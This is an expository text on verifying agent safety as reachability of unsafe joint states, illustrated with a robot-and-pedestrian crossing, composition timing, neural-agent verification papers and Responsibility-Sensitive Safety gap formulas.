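# Safety of an agent in its environment, specified and checked as reachability of unsafe joint states

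## Transition systems, agents and environments

Reachability analysis is a way to find out whether a system can ever get into a situation that its designers have forbidden. Many such systems consist of an agent and its environment. The agent observes and chooses actions. It might be a delivery robot, the collision-avoidance controller of an aircraft, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. The environment is everything else whose state matters to safety and which responds to the agent's actions, such as the people in the street, the other aircraft, or the files that the commands change.

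It is difficult to show that a robot can never reach a forbidden situation, because a robot that has made a thousand trips without harm may still reach one on a trip that nobody has tried. *POLAR-Express* (2023), a paper on checking controllers built from neural networks, makes the same point about simulation, where runs from a sample of starting states cannot establish that no run ends in a collision with an obstacle. An answer has to cover all possible trips, which requires a model that defines exactly which trips are possible.

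### States, runs and the reachable set

The model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, some of them starting states, and a rule for which states can follow which. For example, each state of a lift combines a floor with a door position, open or shut, and the rule lets the lift change floors only while the doors are shut. The starting state might be the ground floor with the doors shut.

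A state must contain everything about the present that affects what can happen next. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, stresses that what a program does at any point depends only on its current state, not on what happened earlier. If the past seems to matter, the description of the state is incomplete. For example, a lift that must still stop at the third floor because someone pressed a button a minute ago is in a different state from an otherwise identical lift with no calls waiting.

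A transition system consists of a set S of states, a subset S₀ of starting states and a relation R ⊆ S × S, where (s, s′) ∈ R means that s′ can come directly after s. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, use much the same structure. They also label each state with the basic facts that hold in it ("the doors are open"), and they require every state to have at least one successor, so that a run can always continue. One can model a halted machine by letting it repeat its last state forever.

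A run is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in a starting state and where each later state is a permitted successor of the one before. Any day's travel of the lift that the rule allows is a run, whether or not it ever takes place.

The rule often allows several successors to a state, which is called nondeterminism. For example, a model can let a person waiting at a kerb either step out or keep waiting, without assigning a probability to either. Lee and Seshia's textbook *Introduction to Embedded Systems* models a pedestrian this way at a crossing with a traffic light. The pedestrian is absent, waiting or crossing. From "absent", two transitions are always possible. Either the pedestrian remains absent, or one arrives and asks to cross. The model doesn't specify how likely an arrival is, and it equally allows a run in which nobody ever arrives and one with a constant stream of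 people. Lee and Seshia classify models with probabilities separately, as stochastic.

Leaving probabilities out keeps the model simple. Lee and Seshia remark that a realistic model of pedestrian flow through a city would be very complicated, and much more detailed than the design of a traffic light needs. Leaving them out also makes a safety result stronger. If no run of the nondeterministic model reaches an unsafe state, the result holds however busy the street is, and nobody has to estimate how busy that is. The drawback is that a rare sequence of events counts as much as a common one, so a design can fail the check because of a run that would hardly ever occur.

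The reachable set contains every state that some run from a starting state visits, and it can be much smaller than S. If the lift needs a key for the basement and nobody has the key, the model still includes states with the lift in the basement, but no run reaches them. In Lee and Seshia's traffic light example, the light for cars is red, green, pending or yellow, where "pending" means that the light is still green but a pedestrian has asked to cross. A counter of seconds runs from 0 to 60, which gives 4 × 61 = 244 states. Yellow lasts only five seconds, so the counter never exceeds 5 while the light is yellow, and only 61 × 3 + 6 = 189 of the 244 states are reachable.

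### The loop between agent and environment

An agent and its environment affect each other in a loop. The agent receives an observation that depends on the environment's state, then chooses an action. The environment responds by changing state, often in one of several possible ways, and the next observation depends on the new state. When the agent is a neural network, as in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021), the observation is the network's input and the action is its output. The same loop describes other agents, such as a robot that follows ten handwritten rules.

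The agent and the environment are each incomplete on their own, because the next step of each depends on an input from outside it. Lee and Seshia write the transition rule of such a machine as a function that maps a state and an input to a set of possible pairs, each consisting of a next state and an output. If the agent's outputs serve as the environment's inputs, and the environment's outputs as the agent's inputs, the two form a single transition system that needs no outside input. Each state of this system is a joint state, which consists of the agent's state and the environment's state at one moment.

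The modeller decides where to draw the line between agent and environment. If the agent is the software that steers a robot, the robot's brakes belong to the environment, because worn brakes respond late to the software's commands. The model should also distinguish the agent's observation from the joint state. A child behind a parked van is part of the joint state whether or not the robot's camera detects the child, since a collision depends on where the child is.

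For example, a delivery robot and a pedestrian might share a crossing without lights. The robot crosses repeatedly with parcels, and at any moment it is either moving or standing still. The pedestrian is either at the kerb or in the road. Of the four joint states, the only unsafe one is the robot moving while the pedestrian is in the road. The robot has to move to deliver parcels, and a person in the road is safe if nothing is coming, so someone who examined the robot's states and the pedestrian's states separately would find nothing to forbid.

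Suppose the robot and the pedestrian act one at a time, in any order (the next section compares this with other ways of joining two machines). At the start the robot is standing and the pedestrian is at the kerb. On each of its turns, the robot looks at the road and moves if it is clear or stands if somebody is there. An attentive pedestrian steps out only while the robot is standing. Three of the four joint states are then reachable. The unsafe one, with the robot moving and the pedestrian in the road, is not, because the robot never sets off while the pedestrian is in the road and the pedestrian never steps out while the robot is moving.

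The same robot is unsafe if the pedestrian is heedless rather than attentive and may step out at any time. The system can then reach the bad state in two steps. The robot finds the road clear and moves, and then the pedestrian steps out in front of it.

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* defines a safe agent by its outputs alone. Each safety property specifies a region of inputs and a set of unsafe actions, and the agent is safe if the network cannot produce any of those actions from an input in that region. This is a useful check on a component. But the crossing robot would pass it with the property "never choose to move when somebody is in the road" and still run into the heedless pedestrian, because the harm comes from what the pedestrian does after the robot has chosen.

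Computer scientists had met the same difficulty much earlier, in programs with several concurrent processes. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) considers a producer that puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer that takes them out. The aim is to prove that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Lamport attaches an assertion about the variables to each point in each process and shows that each process's own steps keep its assertions true. But a step of the consumer could falsify an assertion that was true when the producer reached it, so the proof must also show that neither process makes the other's assertions false.

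### Safety and liveness

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The 1977 paper divides the properties one wants to prove of a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Clarke and colleagues summarize these as "nothing bad happens" and "something good happens". At the crossing, "the robot never moves while the pedestrian is in the road" is a safety property, and "a pedestrian who wants to cross eventually does" is a liveness property.

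A system can be safe without doing anything useful. With the attentive pedestrian, the robot may set off first and, since the road stays clear, never have a reason to stop. No collision occurs, but the pedestrian waits at the kerb forever. A robot that never leaves the depot is also safe, whatever the pedestrians do. A proof of safety therefore doesn't establish that the system does anything worthwhile, and its designers have to state and check that separately.

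Safety and liveness properties also differ in how a violation can be shown. If a safety property fails, it fails at an identifiable moment, and a record of the execution up to that moment proves the failure whatever happens afterwards (a later section builds its search methods on this fact). No finite record can prove that the pedestrian will never cross, because the chance may come in the next minute. The liveness property "the pedestrian gets across eventually" becomes a safety property when given a deadline, as in "the pedestrian gets across within two minutes", because a record showing the pedestrian still at the kerb after two minutes proves a violation. Many requirements that sound like liveness properties become safety properties once they include a numerical limit. Lamport recounts that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in 1985 that every correctness property, meaning one that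 is true or false of an individual execution, is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

For safety, everything comes down to two sets of joint states. One is the reachable set. The other is the unsafe set, which contains the joint states that the specification forbids. The system is safe exactly when the two share no state:

Reach ∩ Unsafe = ∅

A system is safe if none of its reachable states is unsafe. If one is, the run that leads to it proves the system unsafe. Lee and Seshia apply this criterion to their traffic light and pedestrian models, joined into one system. The unsafe states are those in which the light is green for cars while the pedestrian is crossing. The pedestrian has 3 states and the light has 244, which gives 732 combinations. Only 188 of these are reachable, and the light is red in every reachable state where the pedestrian is crossing, so the crossing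 is safe in the model.

A safety requirement about the past, such as "the robot must sound its horn before it moves off", can be expressed as a set of unsafe states if the state includes a variable that records whether the horn has sounded. The unsafe states are then those in which the robot is moving and the horn has not sounded. Lamport notes that every safety property can be expressed this way by adding variables.

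### From communication protocols to agents

The method grew out of work on communication protocols, where both parts of the system are machines that exchange messages. In 1969 Bartlett, Scantlebury and Wilkinson modelled the two ends of a link as finite-state machines and pointed out a flaw in an earlier protocol. Gregor von Bochmann introduced reachability analysis in 1978. The global state consists of the state of each party and the messages in transit, and the analyst follows all possible sequences of steps to look for faults such as deadlock, in which every party is waiting for a message and none is in transit. Programs were then mostly verified by hand-written proofs, which Clarke and colleagues remember as tedious and hopeless for large programs. In 1981 Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Sifakis independently in France, founded model checking, which replaces the proof with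 an automatic search through the graph of states and can return a counterexample, a run that shows how the property fails. Model checking was first met mostly with confusion and lack of interest, but hardware companies came to use it routinely, and its three founders received the Turing Award for 2007. Reachability analysis was later applied to learned agents. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) cites a 2018 paper by Akintunde, Lomuscio, Maganti and Pirovano, *Reachability analysis for neural agent-environment systems*. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer compute a set that is certain to contain every reachable state and conclude that the system is safe if all the unsafe states lie outside it. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) addresses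 a question familiar from the protocol work of the 1970s, namely which states the system could end in from a given set of starting states.

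## Composing an agent with its environment

The composition is the rule that joins an agent and its environment into one transition system over joint states. It specifies what the agent sees, how soon it acts on what it sees, and whether the two change state together or in turns. These choices can determine whether the system is safe, even when the agent, the environment and the unsafe set stay the same.

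### One step of the joint system

Let A be the set of agent states and E the set of environment states. A joint state is a pair (a, e), so the set of all joint states is A × E. The composition needs three functions:

- The observation function o : E → O gives what the agent perceives in each environment state.
- The action rule α : A × O → Act × A takes the agent's state and its observation, and returns an action and the agent's next state.
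- The environment transition function τ : E × Act → 2^E takes the environment's state and the action, and returns the set of environment states that can come next (2^E is the set of all subsets of E).

In a step from (a, e), the agent observes o(e). The action rule then gives an action and a new agent state, (u, a′) = α(a, o(e)). The environment moves to some state e′ in τ(e, u), and the new joint state is (a′, e′). The transition relation therefore contains the pair ((a, e), (a′, e′)) exactly when there is an action u with α(a, o(e)) = (u, a′) and e′ ∈ τ(e, u). Together with a set of starting pairs, this relation forms a transition system as defined in the previous section, so the definitions of runs and the reachable set apply unchanged.

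*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) defines composition in essentially this way for any number of agents that act on one environment at the same time. In its model, only the environment is nondeterministic, and an agent's state and observation determine its action. To model an agent that may act in several ways, α has to return a set of possibilities, as τ does.

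The observation function can map different environment states to the same observation. If a parked van hides the kerb, "child behind the van" and "nobody behind the van" are different states in E but look the same to the robot, so it has to do the same thing in both.

The order of events within a step also matters. The lecture slides *Formal System Modeling* (Tripakis, 2019) show that machines in a loop may have no well-defined behaviour if each reacts to the other within the same instant. A loop that amounts to the equation x = ¬x has no solution, and one that amounts to x = x has two, with no rule for choosing between them. Suppose a robot goes exactly when a pedestrian is not going, and the pedestrian goes exactly when the robot is not going. The rules require one of them to go but don't determine which. The definition above avoids this problem because the observation depends on the environment's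 present state, not on the action the agent is about to take.

### Agents with and without memory

An agent is memoryless if its action depends only on its current observation. The set A then has a single element, and the pairs in A × E correspond one to one with the states in E. If we write the action rule simply as a function from observations to actions, the next environment state is some e′ in τ(e, α(o(e))). Only e appears in this expression, so the environment's state already determines everything that can happen next, and the agent adds nothing to the joint state. (Hosseini and colleagues call an agent memoryless when its set of hidden states is empty. Strictly it should have one element, since the product of E with the empty set contains no joint states at all.)

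If an agent's actions depend on its memory, the joint state has to include that memory. Suppose a delivery robot rings a customer's bell twice and then leaves the parcel on the step. Before each of these three actions, the door is shut and the parcel is on board, and the robot chooses its next action by how often it has already rung. A model that recorded only the door and the parcel would have to allow both ringing and leaving the parcel in that state, and so it would include runs in which the robot leaves the parcel without ringing. Adding the count of rings, which is 0, 1 or 2, to the joint state rules out these runs.

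A series of papers on neural agents, most of them from Imperial College London, added these ingredients one by one. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) starts with the simplest case. The agent is a feed-forward neural network, whose output depends only on its present input, and it sees the whole environment state. The environment is deterministic, with a transition function t : S × Act → S, so the successor of s is t(s, act(s)). Runs are sequences of environment states, and each starting state has only one run. In the main example, the environment state is a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the agent's action is the torque it applies to keep the pendulum upright.

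Two years later, *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) let the transition function return a finite set of next states. The agent is still memoryless and runs still consist of environment states, but they now branch. The paper presents this branching as a way to model an environment that the agent cannot fully observe, because such an agent cannot predict the effect of its actions. Yet the function that picks the action still takes the whole state as its input. A gust of wind can be modelled as one of several possible outcomes, but a hidden child has to remain part of the state. The modeller must therefore build an agent that ignores that part of its input, a restriction that an observation function makes explicit.

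Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, had already introduced an observation function and an agent with memory. Their agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step, the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest observation, then computes the action from the new hidden state. The action therefore depends on every observation since the start. The paper still describes the system's evolution in environment states alone, so continuing a run requires knowing its earlier states as well as its latest one. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, combined recurrent agents with environments that branch. In the 2025 paper by Hosseini and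 colleagues, a run is explicitly a sequence of pairs of an environment state and the agents' hidden states. Their specifications refer only to the environment, since an agent's memory is not itself dangerous, but the pairs are still needed to work out which environment states the system can reach.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) poses the problem more generally. A verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property Φ, and determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. Here S and E are complete machines, not sets of states. In slides from 2021, Seshia writes the question as "Does S || E satisfy ϕ?", where || means composition. Because the property applies to the composition, it can be stated without mentioning the learned component. For an autonomous car, the property might require a minimum distance from every other object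 while the car is moving. That is much easier to write down than what it means for a neural network to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

S often includes more than the agent does in the papers on neural agents. In *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit from the same group at Berkeley, the system typically includes the perception software, the controller and the vehicle under control. In the pendulum example, the agent is only the network, and the pendulum belongs to the environment. The Imperial College definitions also specify that the agent acts on the current observation and the environment then responds, whereas the two-bar notation does not specify the timing.

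### A robot and a pedestrian at a crossing

A small example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the delivery robot from the previous section can be far from the crossing, near it, or on it, and cycles through these positions in that order. When it is near, it enters the crossing only if it sees that the pedestrian is away, and otherwise stays where it is. In the other two positions, it moves on without looking.

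The pedestrian is away, waiting at the kerb, or crossing. A pedestrian who is away either stays away or starts waiting. One who is waiting either keeps waiting or starts crossing, and one who is crossing is always away at the next step. Like the heedless pedestrian in the previous section, this one ignores the robot, but always waits at the kerb for at least one step before crossing.

There are 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. The start is (far, away), and the only unsafe state is (cross, crossing).

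Here, the agent's state is the robot's position. We could instead treat only the steering software as the agent and make the robot's position part of the environment, along with the pedestrian. The environment would then have nine states, and the software would be memoryless because it could read the position from its sensors. The joint states and transitions would be the same. Considering only memoryless agents is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, since an agent does not need to remember what it can observe.

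Suppose first that the robot and the pedestrian move simultaneously. Tripakis calls this synchronous composition and describes the components as moving in lock-step. His basic definition allows a step from (s₁, s₂) to (s₁′, s₂′) exactly when each component's own rule allows its part of the step. He calls this definition "naive", because it has no inputs, outputs or shared variables through which the components could affect each other. Under it, the robot could enter the crossing whatever the pedestrian was doing. In the version used here, the robot's move depends on the pedestrian's state at the beginning of the step. This table lists every joint state that the system can reach:

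| Joint state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| (far, away) | (near, away), (near, waiting) |
| (near, away) | (cross, away), (cross, waiting) |
| (near, waiting) | (near, waiting), (near, crossing) |
| (near, crossing) | (near, away) |
| (cross, away) | (far, away), (far, waiting) |
| (cross, waiting) | (far, waiting), (far, crossing) |
| (far, waiting) | (near, waiting), (near, crossing) |
| (far, crossing) | (near, away) |

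Every state on the right also appears on the left, so no run can leave these eight states. The ninth state, (cross, crossing), is therefore unreachable, and the system is safe.

The composed system is safe by a narrow margin. The robot enters the crossing only when the pedestrian was away one step earlier, so the pedestrian can have got no further than the kerb. The pedestrian may start to cross on the next step, but the robot leaves the crossing on that same step. In that case the run goes directly from (cross, waiting) to (far, crossing), and the model has no state in between where they could meet.

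### One move at a time

In an interleaved composition, only one component moves in each step and the other keeps its state. Either may take any number of turns in a row. Suppose the rules for the robot and the pedestrian are the same as before, and the robot still sees the pedestrian's current state whenever it moves. The system can now reach the unsafe state in four steps:

(far, away) → (near, away) → (cross, away) → (cross, waiting) → (cross, crossing)

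The robot makes two moves and enters an empty crossing, as it should. Then the pedestrian makes two moves while the robot stays there. No run is shorter, because the robot and the pedestrian each need two moves to get into position. All nine joint states are reachable.

Interleaving makes no assumption about relative speed. Tripakis gives concurrent software and distributed systems as typical uses of interleaving, and circuits and embedded controllers as typical uses of simultaneous moves. A computer's scheduler may well suspend one program while another runs for a long time. A robot and a pedestrian don't fit either description exactly. They have no common clock, but a working robot doesn't stop acting for an arbitrarily long time while the pedestrian moves.

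Interleaving can be a less cautious choice than simultaneous movement. In the previous section's example, the robot and the attentive pedestrian were safe because they moved one at a time. If they move simultaneously, the robot sees a clear road, the pedestrian sees a standing robot, and both go, so the system reaches its unsafe state in a single step.

An event that occurs between two actions can lead to an accident. *Modeling System Safety Requirements Using Input/Output Constraint Meta-Automata* (Chen and Motet, 2009) describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. If anything in the plant became abnormal, the computer had to leave its valves as they were and sound an alarm. One day it had added catalyst and was just starting to increase the water when a signal reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer held the water at its low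 rate, as specified, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. In Chen and Motet's model, the signal can arrive in any state, including the one between adding the catalyst and opening the water. A model that combined these two actions into a single step would not have included the accident.

Many models use shared actions to mix the two kinds of timing. Components that share an action take it together, and each component takes its other actions alone. Chen and Motet illustrate this with a vending machine and a greedy customer. Pressing a button is an output of the customer and an input of the machine, so both change state. The customer doesn't wait for a candy bar before pressing again, so the composition has a run in which the customer presses one button forever and the machine never dispenses anything.

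With more than two components, the modeller must also decide which of them take part in a shared action. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) considers a swarm of robots that attacks a position defended by a cannon and can approach through either of two waypoints. The cannon blocks one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fires on any robots that gather at the other. The system is unsafe if a robot can reach the target. Being hit is an action that the robots share with the cannon. Under concurrent semantics, every robot that can take part in a shared action must do so, so a blast destroys all the robots at the waypoint. Under interleaved semantics, some robots may stay idle, so a blast may destroy only some of them. The defence therefore works only under concurrent semantics, because under interleaved semantics one of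 two robots that move to the open waypoint together may survive the blast and reach the target.

### Observations that arrive late

So far the robot has always acted on the pedestrian's current state. Real systems take time to collect, process and transmit data, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes, and ignoring the delay can cause dangerous failures. Suppose again that the robot and the pedestrian move simultaneously, but that each observation is one step old. The system then reaches the unsafe state in only two steps:

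(far, away) → (near, waiting) → (cross, crossing)

After the first step the pedestrian is at the kerb, but the robot's latest observation still shows the pedestrian away. The robot enters the crossing as the pedestrian steps out, and they collide. The same two steps would also lead to a collision if the robot's observations were up to date but its camera could not distinguish a waiting pedestrian from an absent one.

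With a delay, the pair (near, waiting) no longer determines what the robot does next. The robot sees "away" and goes if the pedestrian has just arrived at the kerb, but sees "waiting" and stays if the pedestrian was already there one step earlier. The joint state must therefore include the old observation, even though the robot's rule is no more complicated than before. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, of which the system can reach 14, including one that is unsafe.

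The robot would be safe despite the delay if it instead entered only when its old observation showed the pedestrian crossing. The pedestrian must then be away by now, and can at most be waiting when the robot reaches the crossing. However, the robot would never get across unless somebody crossed first. With observations two steps old, the only safe rule is never to enter, because whatever the robot saw, the pedestrian could be in the road by the time it arrives.

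This pattern holds generally. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) studies shields, which are filters that let an agent execute only the actions permitted in the current state. With a delay, the shield has to judge an action before the current state has been observed. If no safe strategy exists from some state with a given delay, none exists with any longer delay. The paper also finds that strategies without memory are no longer enough in general. One reason is that the agent's recent actions may have changed the environment since the last observation, and a memoryless strategy cannot take those actions into account. This problem doesn't arise in the crossing because the pedestrian ignores the robot. *Towards Responsible AI* reports tests of such delay-resilient shields in the driving simulator Carla, where they had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and with other cars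 at intersections.

### Timing as part of the model

The robot's rule, the pedestrian's rule and the unsafe state were the same in all three compositions, but only one was safe. Whether the robot is safe for this pedestrian therefore depends on how the two interact in time. A safety result should state this timing alongside the models of the agent and the environment.

Published results often leave the timing to the software. Tripakis points out that every model checker has its own language and its own way of composing the parts of a model. In his examples, components move together in nuXmv and interleave in Spin. Translating the crossing from one to the other without adjusting it could reverse the answer. With *VERIFAI*, users supply models of the system and the environment, along with a property, and "the simulator defines the form of composition". The toolkit treats the simulator as a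 black box, so perhaps only whoever wrote the simulator knows the exact order of sensing, acting and moving.

The order of updates can change the computed state even within a single environment. In the pendulum example by Akintunde and colleagues, the pendulum starts upright with an angular velocity of 0.1, and the agent applies a constant torque of 0.5. The paper gives an angle of 0.0264 and a velocity of 0.3391 after three steps. These values come from updating the angle with the velocity at the start of each step. The formula printed in the paper uses the velocity at the end of the step, which gives a velocity of 0.3477 and an angle of 0.0390, nearly 50% larger than the reported angle.

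The later sections use a slow robot, which makes the crossing unsafe for a less technical reason than the order of moves. The robot in the table relies on leaving the crossing after exactly one step, which a real robot may fail to do if a wheel slips or a person blocks its way out. The slow robot moves simultaneously with the pedestrian and sees the pedestrian's current state, but from cross it may stay in cross or move to far, so it can remain on the crossing for any number of steps. Everything else about the robot, the pedestrian, the starting state and the unsafe state is unchanged.

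## Unsafe conditions as sets of joint states

The unsafe set U is a subset of A × E, the set of all joint states. Most systems have too many states to list the unsafe ones, so a specification usually gives a predicate, a condition that is either true or false of each joint state. U contains the joint states for which the predicate is true. The predicate "the robot is in cross and the pedestrian is in crossing" is true of one joint state at the crossing, while "the gap is less than 5 m" is true of infinitely many joint states of two cars on a road.

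Verification tools limit which predicates one can write. Akintunde and colleagues build theirs from linear inequalities, such as "the first component of the state plus the second is less than 2", joined by "and" and "or". These can express the gap between two cars, which is the difference between their positions. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the modeller can only approximate it.

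### Conditions on one part and on both

Some predicates, such as "the robot's battery is hotter than 60 °C", depend only on the agent. Others, such as "the reactor is above its temperature limit", depend only on the environment, although the agent's actions may make them true.

A relational condition depends on both the agent's state and the environment's state. Conditions on distance or relative speed are relational, and so is the condition that a software agent has write access while in a protected folder. Suppose the agent's state records its access rights and current folder, and the environment's state records which folders are protected. Having write access in an ordinary folder and reading in a protected one are both harmless. But if the agent has write access, an administrator could make the joint state unsafe by protecting the agent's current folder, even though the agent's state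 hasn't changed.

In general, a relational condition can't be split into one requirement for each part. Suppose we require the robot to stay within a set A_ok of its own states, and the pedestrian within a set E_ok. Together, these requirements permit every pair in A_ok × E_ok. The robot should be free to cross while the pedestrian is away, so A_ok must include cross. The pedestrian should be free to cross while the robot is far, so E_ok must include crossing. But then A_ok × E_ok includes (cross, crossing), the only state we meant to exclude. To exclude it, we must ban either the robot or the pedestrian from ever crossing, which leaves at most six of the eight safe joint states.

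A split works only if swapping the second states of any two safe pairs always gives safe pairs. This holds when U is "the battery is too hot or the reactor is too hot", because each part can avoid overheating on its own. It fails for the crossing and the protected folder, where harm requires two conditions to be true at once.

### A minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for road traffic that relies on relational conditions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

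The simplest rule concerns two cars in one lane. Here the rear car is the agent and the front car is the environment. The rear car must keep a gap that lets it stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes hard. Let v be the rear car's speed and w the front car's. The rule assumes that the rear car takes at most a response time ρ to start braking, accelerates by at most c until then, and afterwards brakes by at least b. It also assumes that the front car brakes by at most B. The minimum safe gap is

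d = max(0, vρ + ½cρ² + (v + cρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance the rear car covers at its present speed before braking | 20 m |
| ½cρ² | Extra distance if it accelerates during that time | 1 m |
| (v + cρ)²/(2b) | Its braking distance from the resulting 22 m/s | 60.5 m |
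| w²/(2B) | The front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 25 m |

The rear car may need 81.5 m to stop and the front car only 25 m, so the minimum gap is 56.5 m. If the front car is so much faster that the rest of the formula is negative, the maximum with 0 makes the minimum gap 0.

The response time has a large effect on the gap. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes an example with the same acceleration and braking values but a response time of 0.3 s, which would reduce the gap here to 34.1 m. Communication delays add to the response time, which matters for driving services that run outside the vehicle. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to these services.

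The proof that this gap is sufficient uses the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows. Because b is smaller than B, after the two cars reach the same speed, the rear car is faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it positive at both. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the rule prevents collisions between cars in a lane.

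### Why the margin is wider than the collision

In a collision, the gap is zero. Under RSS, any gap below d is dangerous, even though people often drive closer than that without an accident. In the example, if the gap is 30 m and the front car brakes hard, the rear car may hit it at up to 14.6 m/s (about 52 km/h), despite responding as the rule requires.

The margin lets a car judge safety from the present state. Hasuo requires an RSS condition to depend only on current values, such as positions and speeds, so that a car can check it instantly. If only a collision counted as unsafe, the car would have to predict what the car ahead might do next to know whether it was following too closely.

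Some measures that use current values are inadequate. Emergency braking systems often use the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019) consider a car at 10 m/s that follows 3 cm behind another at 9.99 m/s. The time to collision is 3 seconds, so a system that brakes only when it falls to 2 seconds would not brake.

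A car can enter the dangerous set without breaking the rule. Suppose the rear car follows at 57 m and the front car brakes. The minimum gap grows as the front car slows, so the situation becomes dangerous almost at once. RSS then requires a "proper response": the rear car must start to brake within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Whoever writes the specification must therefore choose whether U contains the dangerous states or only collisions. If U contains the dangerous states, the rear car must keep more than the minimum gap so that sudden braking in front doesn't take the cars into U. If U contains only collisions, the minimum gap can still serve as a rule for the controller and as a step in the proof.

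*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses several thresholds in this way. For stationary obstacles, the specification requires only that the robot's distance from the obstacle be greater than zero. The proof shows that this distance always exceeds the robot's braking distance. The controller lets the robot accelerate only at a still greater distance, because the robot will travel some way before its next decision. For a robot that moves at 1 m/s, can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², and decides every 0.1 s, the three thresholds are 0, 0.5 and 0.71 m.

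### Objections to the rule

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision in the middle of braking if the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares only the places where the cars stop. Suppose we swap the braking values in the example, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4. The formula then gives a minimum gap of 1.25 m. But the rear car needs 7.5 m, because it gains 3 m on the front car during the response time and another 4.5 m before their speeds are equal. Either of two changes fixes this. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases and use the larger result, while Hasuo states explicitly that b must be smaller than B.

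Values that nobody knows exactly are harder to deal with. The front car may have unusually good brakes, and the rear car's tyres may be on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculate the minimum gap for two cars at 25 m/s under many combinations of braking ability, and the results range from 1.4 m to 727 m. A car that always kept the worst-case gap would be useless on a dry summer road. They therefore divide driving conditions into small regions, such as dry, flat motorway or icy hills, and prove the rule safe within each. The car then has to recognise which region it is in, and it may be wrong, so the safety of the whole system still depends on the probability that it chooses correctly.

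A higher value of B, the hardest the front car is assumed to brake, covers more real cars but requires a longer gap. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example would be 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other. IEEE (2026), an engineering organisation, reports that in May 2026 it extended its standard on such assumptions to more scenarios and road users.

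The caution built into RSS can be a drawback. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenarios, treats it as desirable in a safety guarantee but unhelpful in a search for critical situations, so it uses a variant in which cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can. To make RSS less disruptive on the road, *Vision Zero* proposes braking gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. This is more comfortable, but the system still has to enforce gaps that many drivers don't keep.

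Another objection, from *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), is that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from the proper response in a way that helps somebody else. RSS requires drivers to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another, but only by manoeuvres within its other limits, so a driver who brakes harder than B to spare a child would break the rule. This is a good reason not to use RSS alone to decide who was at fault, but it doesn't affect the proof that cars that follow the rules avoid collisions.

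### Contact with a robot that has stopped

Suppose a pedestrian looking at a phone walks into a robot that is standing still. If U includes all contact, this state is unsafe, and almost no robot that goes out among people can be safe. Cars have the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by other cars can't stop them from hitting it, and that it can avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

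Mitsch and colleagues therefore use a requirement called passive safety, which forbids contact only while the robot is moving. The pedestrian's collision with the standing robot is then outside U. To apply this to the slow robot at the crossing, we have to split its state cross, which now covers both driving over the crossing and standing on it because a wheel has slipped. With separate moving and standing states, the predicate can forbid only the moving one while the pedestrian is crossing.

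However, passive safety allows a robot to stop directly in front of a cyclist. Mitsch and colleagues call the stronger requirement "passive friendly safety", under which the robot must also leave others enough room to stop. A cyclist who rides at 5 m/s, reacts within 1 s and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so the robot must halt at least that far away. If the cyclist then keeps going and hits the robot, the robot isn't at fault.

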